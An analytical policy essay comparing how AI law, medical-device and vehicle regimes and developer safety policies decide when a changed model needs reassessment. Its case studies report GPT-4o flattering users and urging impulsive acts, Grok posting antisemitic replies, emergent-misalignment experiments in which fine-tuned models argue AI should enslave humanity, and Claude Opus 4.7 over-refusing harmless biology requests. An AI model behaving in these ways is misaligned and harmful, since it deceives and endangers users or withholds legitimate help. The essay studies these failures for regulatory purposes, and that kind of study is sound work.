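The Commission's best reply is that small modifications remain the original provider's responsibility. If the provider cannot foresee the effects of a very large modification, this implies that it can and should foresee those of small ones. The code supports this by requiring safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider distributes the model. This works reasonably well when the provider keeps the parameters on its own servers and can cut off a customer, but badly once anyone can download them. The provider cannot recall the copies, and the modifier, who is not a provider, appears to have no duties under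 this part of the Act.

The relative threshold also allows larger modifications as models grow. A modifier of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could use 3×10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a provider, which is thirty times the amount at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, so this gap will widen quickly unless the Commission changes the rule.

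Nor does training compute capture improvements that happen without training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the Act's compute threshold does not take inference into account, and cites four ways to build a highly capable model below the line:

- fine-tuning a smaller model
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding a model
- spending unusually large amounts of compute on inference.

This criticism is right about the thresholds but less so about the regime as a whole, because the code lists more inference compute as a reason to update the model report. The weakness is therefore mostly in the rules for companies that modify someone else's model. A company that gives such a model new tools and lets it run ten times as long on each task uses no training compute, so the one-third rule can never apply to it.

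It also matters which compute is counted. When a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a "teacher" model (distillation), the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. It does count the compute used to generate non-public training data, including data the developer discards. The developer can therefore acquire some of the teacher's abilities while recording only a fraction of the compute used to train it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that it is also unclear what counts as a model in the first place, which adds to the uncertainty about how much change creates a new one.

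A company can check its own compute figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stresses that regulators rely on self-reported numbers and have no independent technical way to verify them. To find out whether a firm had used 8×10²⁴ or 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, an authority would have to ask the firm for its records.

A single threshold is hard to justify when the consequences of crossing it differ so much. For a model without systemic risk, the modifier's duties amount to some extra documentation and a policy on data, so a much lower threshold would add little burden. For a model with systemic risk, a small firm could hardly carry out the full set of duties, which is a good reason for a high threshold, but small changes to these models could also do the most harm. A separate rule for modifications that deliberately remove safeguards, whatever their size, would deal with the worst cases without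 affecting ordinary fine-tuning. It would need a workable test of intent or effect and an exemption for some legitimate researchers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

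The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. Mätzler's company represents model providers in the EU, so this account is close to the events but comes from the providers' side. The office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. Those companies may be the first to notice when an update has changed a model in ways its provider has not documented.

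According to Stan, the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. With so few staff, the office could examine a few important models closely but not every update to them, so it will have to rely heavily on the providers' own reports. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft regulation that would set out how the Commission evaluates models and selects independent experts to help, and what procedural safeguards apply before it imposes a fine.

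The Commission promised to review the guidelines when practical experience, technology or the market made this necessary. It expects more modifiers to become providers as modifications use more compute. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have revised the one-third rule or published a decision on whether a particular modifier had become a provider.

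## Frontier model laws in the United States and developers' own thresholds

Congress has not passed a law on large AI models, so states have begun passing their own. California and New York regulate "frontier models", which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Neither state approves models before release, but developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the two laws are very similar. Both leave developers largely to decide what "substantially" means, so the companies' own safety policies are important.

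### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*, a developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it releases a frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers, which according to National Law Review are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains all this information.

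The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead explain in a published "frontier AI framework" how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must comply with its framework, but it can change the definition without anyone's agreement if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The FDA prevents this for medical devices by treating a change to a manufacturer's change control plan as a change to the device. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so the phrase is undefined for them.

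Under an earlier California bill, SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls SB 53 a pared-down successor and adds that early drafts let the Attorney General make rules about its definitions. In the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature, so no California agency can define "substantially modified" by regulation.

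A sensible reading would be that a modification is substantial if it makes something in the last report wrong. Adding video output would change the list of outputs, and a jump in the model's ability to help with biological weapons would change the risk summary. A change in tone would probably affect neither. Carmakers similarly check whether an update alters the file behind a vehicle's approval.

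There is little public evidence of how developers interpret the phrase. Before the law applied, companies usually published a system card for a model with a new name or number, and sometimes a shorter addendum for a closely related model. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI covered GPT-5.1 with an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. A company that continues this practice will comply when it releases a model under a new name or number. Compliance is harder to check for updates that keep the old name, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because outsiders may not know that there is anything to report.

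Another duty in SB 53 does not depend on the phrase. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An official who compared two summaries might notice gradual change that no single update would have revealed, but the summaries cover only what the company has assessed.

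### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York also requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model. Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that large developers must likewise state in their frameworks when a change is big enough to require a report.

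New York could still end up with a clearer test than California. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the law. Those rules could presumably specify what counts as substantial.

The RAISE Act only partly addresses companies that change someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, deploys, licenses or hosts another company's model, or builds applications on it. Fine-tuning is not on that list. It is unclear whether a firm that briefly fine-tunes a model trained with 2×10²⁶ FLOP has itself "trained" a frontier model, whereas the EU's one-third rule settles the equivalent question.

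The original developer seems to keep some responsibility for a model that others modify. According to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer that reports a safety incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of what it knows. This is more realistic than expecting the developer to know how others have changed its model, but the state may then get a report from a company that cannot explain the incident.

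### Colorado's test for high-risk systems

Colorado's 2024 AI law is closer to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination by AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of such discrimination. A deployer must repeat its impact assessment within 90 days after the modified system becomes available, so the reassessment can come after the release.

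Like Article 43(4) of the AI Act, the Colorado law exempts planned learning. The exemption covers changes that result from a system's continued learning after release, if the deployer determined them in advance in the initial impact assessment and the technical documentation includes them. Colorado's definition is much narrower than the European one because it concerns only discrimination. Retraining that made a hiring tool equally worse for every group would probably not count as a substantial modification in Colorado, but it could affect compliance with the AI Act's accuracy requirement.

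In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to rework the text. The 2024 wording is useful as a model for drafting such a test, but companies in Colorado may no longer have to follow it.

### When developers promise to test again

Large AI companies publish policies on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These policies must specify how much a model can change before the company repeats its tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

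Effective compute combines raw computation with improvements in method. If a better training technique makes a model perform as though it had been trained with four times as much computation, its effective compute is four times as high, even if the actual amount stayed the same. Effective compute is therefore a better guide to capability than the raw compute used in the EU's one-third rule. It is also easier to dispute, because the company has to estimate it from test scores.

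In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, explaining that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. The policy used calendar time for these improvements because Anthropic had no good way to measure how much they added. It compared each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so small updates counted cumulatively.

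OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numbers. All three companies later moved towards judgement:

| Developer | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or three months (2023), then six months (2024), of accumulated improvements | A risk report every three to six months, with further analysis if a released model is significantly more capable than those in the last report (February 2026) |
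| OpenAI | More than twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (December 2023) | Any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | Regular tests of its most powerful models, and tests of any whose capabilities may have risen exceptionally (February 2025) |

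The companies revise these policies often, and newer versions may have replaced those in the right-hand column.

The early rules could require new tests at very different points. If each update multiplied a model's effective compute by 1.5, OpenAI's rule would have required new tests after the second update (2.25 times the baseline), Anthropic's after the fourth (about 5.1 times) and Google DeepMind's after the fifth (about 7.6 times), unless the time limits came first. None of the companies showed that its multiple was the right one.

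OpenAI's later rule covers the widest range of changes, because it also applies when the company changes how it deploys a model, for example by letting customers fine-tune it or by releasing its parameters. It resembles the EU code of practice, under which a provider must update its report if a change undermines the case for the model's safety. Google DeepMind's rule depends on a large increase in capability, so it would be less likely to cover a change in safeguards or access. Anthropic's rule combines a regular report with a comparison of capabilities.

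Dropping the numbers was probably right, since a threshold in effective compute looks more exact than it is. But an outsider could check whether a model had passed the fourfold mark much more easily than whether it is "significantly more capable". The decision that an update is too small to test also shouldn't be made by a researcher who wants to launch it next week.

Calendar rules have a different weakness, because they become looser as progress speeds up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that speed, six months bring about as much progress as a year did before. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also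 says it has reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.

### Amodei's proposal for a federal law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks voluntary policies are no longer enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of development.

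Under the proposal, as Parekh (2026) describes it in the industry newsletter *AI*, government agencies or testers they license would examine models for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to national security. The government could block a model's release or stop a company from training one internally. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. A qualified agency would also block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. In September Amodei suggested limiting compute as an alternative, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

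This would be much closer to reapproval than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it goes further than the plan Anthropic published in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that plan would have let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests, as in aviation regulation. Under OpenAI's June proposal, the evaluator could not block a deployment. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay hours after Amodei's, calling for shared limits on capability, but Parekh points out that it gives the government no role and proposes no enforcement.

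The federal government already plans to set its own threshold. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes an executive order that told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government confidential access to those models for review. Unless the agencies share the benchmark, a developer cannot determine for itself whether an update has crossed the threshold.

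### What would count as a stronger model

Amodei's principles have different triggers. Constantin reports that companies would assess risks each time they started to train or internally deploy a new frontier model. Under the speed limit, a company with a model that is "significantly more capable", in Parekh's paraphrase, would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

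Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the speed limit for itself. It promises that for 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise and finds it hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that AI needs six more generations of Claude models to reach a critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic. The wait would then add at most 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540.

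Neither Parekh nor Häggström reports a numerical threshold for "significantly more capable" or "advances the frontier". That is understandable because Amodei presents his framework as an early outline, but a law would have to settle at least three points.

- **Whether later training creates a new model.** Under the European Commission's approach, a provider's later training continues the same model. If Congress copied that approach, a company could add a great deal of capability after pre-training without having to do a new risk assessment.
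- **The baseline for the waiting period.** If the law compared each update with the one before, cumulative drift could make a model far more capable without any wait. A fixed baseline, such as the last model that went through the wait, would solve this.
- **Whose frontier counts.** If "the frontier" means the best model in the industry, a company in third place could double its model's abilities and never have to wait. If it means the company's own best model, that company would have to wait even though its model was still behind its rivals'.

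### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules for their own benefit (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) suggests that the companies may want regulation to cement their market position and block new competitors. Sacks had objected in September that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

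Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf does not think he should set the pace. Amodei may not disagree, since Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports him saying that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

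In response to the point about permission, Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that do not (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a reprint of the column by VandeHei and Allen). He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

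The content of the proposal is better evidence than the company's record. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a small model would be exempt. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would ask for the opposite on both points.

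However, the rules could still protect the leaders from a challenger that was about to catch up. A company reaching the frontier for the first time would need licensed testers, resident evaluators and a safety case that satisfied an agency, while the leaders would already have all three. The leaders would also have the most influence over the capability thresholds, because they would have the most experience of testing near them. A waiting period that applied only to models ahead of the whole industry would slow the leaders and help challengers, but one that compared each company's new model with its previous one would also hold back a challenger that was still behind.

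## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and other small changes with large effects

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new one under the same name. OpenAI withdrew the new one a few days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. These are OpenAI's own accounts, but they are easier to believe because much of what they admit is embarrassing.

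### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models through post-training, further training after the large pre-training run. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

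The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

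A modest change in the weights given to reward signals can reverse which answer training favors. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

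The updated model complimented users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which raised concerns about mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### The checks that the update passed

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the combined model before release. Results from automated tests of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their results with those of other users, people seemed to like it.

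None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model. If training had taught the model to win approval, the model was likely to do well on a test that measured approval.

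Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

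### Where a rule could have stopped it

The best opportunity to stop the update was between the testers' comments and the start of the rollout. A rule based on training compute or new capabilities would probably have let the update through, because OpenAI had changed the model's manner without making it much more powerful. An outside reviewer who saw only the test scores would probably have approved it too. Besides testing each change separately, OpenAI tested the combined model, as the FDA expects of device makers, but it did not test for sycophancy.

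An acceptance criterion for sycophancy would have had a good chance of stopping the release. For example, OpenAI could have required the new version to agree with users' false or harmful statements no more often than the old one. Such criteria work only for problems that someone has anticipated, but OpenAI had anticipated this one in its Model Spec. A reviewer who compared the Model Spec with the list of release tests could have seen that no test covered sycophancy, without running the model.

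A rule could also have required further testing whenever expert testers had a doubt they couldn't explain. That might catch problems nobody had foreseen, but it would also delay harmless updates, because a new version will often feel odd to people who know the old one. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to estimate how many harmless updates the rule would delay.

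After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small. These commitments are voluntary, and OpenAI still decides whether a concern is serious enough to stop a launch.

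### Grok: a change of instructions alone

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, so that case cannot show how much each one mattered. A failure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes closer to showing the effect of a single small change. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

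Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code upstream of the Grok bot, which brought old instructions back into use. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, as The Decoder also reported.

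xAI searched for the cause through ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which part matters, and identified three passages. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they come to 55 words. According to xAI, they made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and repeat the hate speech already present in a thread.

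A change like this involves no training, so it would not trigger the European Commission's one-third rule, but UN Regulation 156 would at least require a carmaker to assess it.

The evidence for xAI's explanation is limited. The statement that Engadget quotes contains no figures from the ablations, and xAI had also released an update to Grok on 4 July, days earlier. xAI sells access to its model, so it has reason to prefer a faulty prompt as the explanation. Even if xAI is right, the effect of the 55 words also depended on the model and the extremist posts it was reading. Another model might have responded much more mildly.

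xAI already had a review rule. After an incident in May 2025, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to modify Grok's prompts without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, the signatories asked what checks xAI had introduced since then. One possible reason why they failed is that the July change was to code that fed instructions to the bot, and reviewers may have been watching only the prompt itself. A review rule for prompts has to cover everything that can put text in front of the model.

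### Emergent misalignment: 6,000 examples of insecure code

Researchers can isolate the effect of a change more easily than a company can after an accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions to use violence to make quick money and arguments that AI should enslave humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. On eight chosen open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

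The controls make the result convincing. Giordani (2025) explains in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user's request gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The flawed code alone therefore cannot have been the cause. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

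The amount of training was tiny. If the examples average 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the set contains 2.4 million tokens. For a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need about two million times as much data to reach a third of the original training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When they mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. Training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, but a developer has to notice the problem before fixing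 it.

Later studies have found the effect in many models, but its size varies widely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Dickson that found a misalignment rate of only 0.68% in nine open models, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning.

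These rates are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers, and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore used one procedure for eight open models and thirteen harmful datasets, with 3,202 test items. Models trained on matching harmless data showed almost no effect. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so an updated model could, for example, pass a test based on the overall rate despite having become much more deceptive.

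Kaplan's own experiment shows how a review could miss the problem. He fine-tuned a small Qwen model, which can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice with a growing share of harmful examples. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, which could reveal damage that a safety test in the default setting had missed. Kaplan tested only two small models, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

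The experiments are good evidence that a small change *can* have a large and unexpected effect. But developers do not normally train their models on thousands of deliberately bad answers, so we can learn little from the experiments about ordinary updates.

### How much models change behind a fixed name

These three cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often small changes cause trouble. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If the April update was the only bad one, the failure rate was one in five, but with so few updates the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

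The broadest count comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). For more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers, where an endpoint is the address through which programs call a particular model. Every hour they sent each endpoint a single letter and recorded the probabilities it returned for the next token. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly available parameters, which several companies host, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

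The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software, or show whether users would notice any difference. Chauvin and colleagues set a high bar for reporting a change, so they may have missed some. Their results suggest that endpoints are fairly stable when the provider promises a fixed version.

OpenAI can point other model names at newer versions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through one such name in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 14 long conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared the results with an earlier run of the same prompts. In August 2025, harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. The improvement was large,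 but the sample was small, and GPT-4o hardly changed over the same period.

Users of chat apps have even less information about such changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in its chat interface. On 23 days the model gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days in September it gave the end of August. Models are often wrong about their cutoffs, but its writing and judgments also differed on those six days, which suggests that users were getting a different model or configuration under the same name.

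More studies compare successive versions with different names. These say nothing about hidden changes, but they do show how much an ordinary update can alter:

- Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested upgrades of small open models on a set of programming problems. The older versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those.
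- *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that all five version updates it examined changed how severely AI models marked essays, in no consistent direction.
- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives sycophancy scores for three generations of Google's Gemini models. The score rose from 1.90 to 2.64 and then fell back to 2.01, so a newer model was not reliably less sycophantic.

The effect of one update also doesn't reliably predict the effect of the next. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Version 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless requests, up from 32.9%. It caught no more of the dangerous ones, because the earlier versions already refused all of them.

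## Where the definitions agree and where they differ

There was little warning of the effects of OpenAI's April 2025 update, and in experiments, a tiny amount of fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour across unrelated subjects. A reapproval rule therefore can't rely on how large a change looks. Lawmakers have chosen several alternatives, which the table compares on seven questions. The column on general-purpose models combines the EU's code of practice, which covers a provider's own updates, with the one-third rule, which covers companies that modify someone else's model.

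| | AI Act, high-risk systems | US devices, 510(k) | EU devices, MDR | Vehicle type approval | EU general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the baseline? | System as first assessed | Last cleared version | Certified device | Approved type, with its file and test results | Latest model report; for outside modifiers, the original model's training compute | Not stated |
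| What does the trigger depend on? | Compliance or purpose | Risk, performance or purpose | Risk, performance or conditions of use | Whether the file and tests still fit | Risk and capability; for outside modifiers, size | The developer's own definition |
| Do improvements count? | Unclear | Yes, if significant | Probably | Only if they outdate the file or tests | Gains in capability do; gains in safety probably don't | The developer's own definition |
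| Who decides? | Provider; a notified body for some biometric systems | Manufacturer, then the FDA | Manufacturer, then the notified body | Manufacturer, then the authority | Provider or modifier | Developer |
| Is review before or after release? | Before, usually by the provider itself | Before | Before | Before | Before, by the provider; the AI Office may get the report afterwards | No review; report due by release |
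| Can changes be authorised in advance? | Yes, in the first assessment | Yes, through a change plan | Unclear; a proposed reform would allow it | No | No | No provision |
| Are small changes added up? | Yes in principle, but on no schedule | Yes | No explicit rule | In effect, yes | Partly, through six-monthly reports on the most capable models | If the developer chooses |

Most regulators compare a changed product with a version that someone has assessed, rather than with the previous release. This largely ensures that small changes are counted together, even without a separate rule for them. It is less effective where the company can change the baseline itself, as it can with its model reports under the EU code of practice. A new 510(k) clearance also changes the baseline, but only after the FDA has reviewed the evidence.

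In every regime, the company makes the first decision about whether a change needs approval. The FDA or a notified body reviews the change only if the manufacturer has already concluded that it must. The regimes differ in what the company must record when it decides that no review is needed. An American device maker keeps a letter to file, and a carmaker must record its reasons for every update. Under the AI Act, point 6 of Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe "relevant changes" during the system's life. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this duty into questions for vendors of hiring tools. The vendor defines "relevant change" itself, logs the date, person responsible and justification for each one, and considers whether any of them was a substantial modification. An auditor who relied on that log would not see changes that fell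 outside the vendor's definition.

Article 43(6), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, lets the Commission require outside assessment by notified bodies for hiring tools and the other Annex III systems that now rely on self-assessment. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### The same five updates

The wording of these rules matters less than what they require in practice, so the next table applies each regime to the same five updates. The example product is one the regime covers: a hiring tool or ward monitor, a tumour detector, driver assistance or a chat model. In every case, the original company makes the change, and no plan or earlier assessment covers it. "Yes" means that the company needs a new assessment of some kind, even if it does this itself.

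| Update | AI Act, high-risk systems | US devices, 510(k) | EU devices, MDR | Vehicle type approval | EU general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix that restores the specified behaviour | Probably no: Article 3(23) | No, if it does nothing else: 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3)(i), with the FDA's software guidance | Probably no: Annex IX, Section 4.10 | No, if the old tests still apply: UN Regulation 156 | No: code of practice |
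| Retraining on newer data of the same kind | **Unclear**: Article 3(23), "affected" | Probably yes: 807.81(a)(3)(i) | Probably yes: Section 4.10 | **Unclear**: Regulation 156, "no longer cover" | Only if capabilities or tendencies change materially: code of practice |
| Replacement of the underlying model | Probably yes: Article 3(23) | Yes: 807.81(a)(3)(i) | Yes: Section 4.10 | Yes, at least an extension: Regulation 156 and the EU vehicle regulation | Yes, if it comes from a new pre-training run: Commission guidelines |
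| Extension to a new group of people | **Unclear**: Article 3(23), intended purpose | Probably yes: 807.81(a)(3)(ii) | Yes: Section 4.10, conditions for use | No direct counterpart, since the approval covers vehicles rather than drivers | Only if people use the model in materially different ways: code of practice |
| Loosened alert threshold | Probably yes: Article 3(23) | Yes: 807.81(a)(3)(i) | Yes: Section 4.10 | Yes, if it alters a declared value or outdates a test: Regulation 156 | Yes, if the case for the model's safety relies on it: code of practice |

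California's and New York's laws would add little to this table. Under both, replacing the model means releasing a new frontier model, which requires a new report. For the other four updates, the answer depends on the developer's own framework.

The regimes agree about bug fixes because a fix that restores the specification brings the product closer to its baseline. This agreement helps less with learned software. If a tumour detector misses tumours in patients with pacemakers, engineers have no line of code to correct that departs from a written specification. They will probably have to retrain the model, and the law is less settled on retraining than on any other kind of update.

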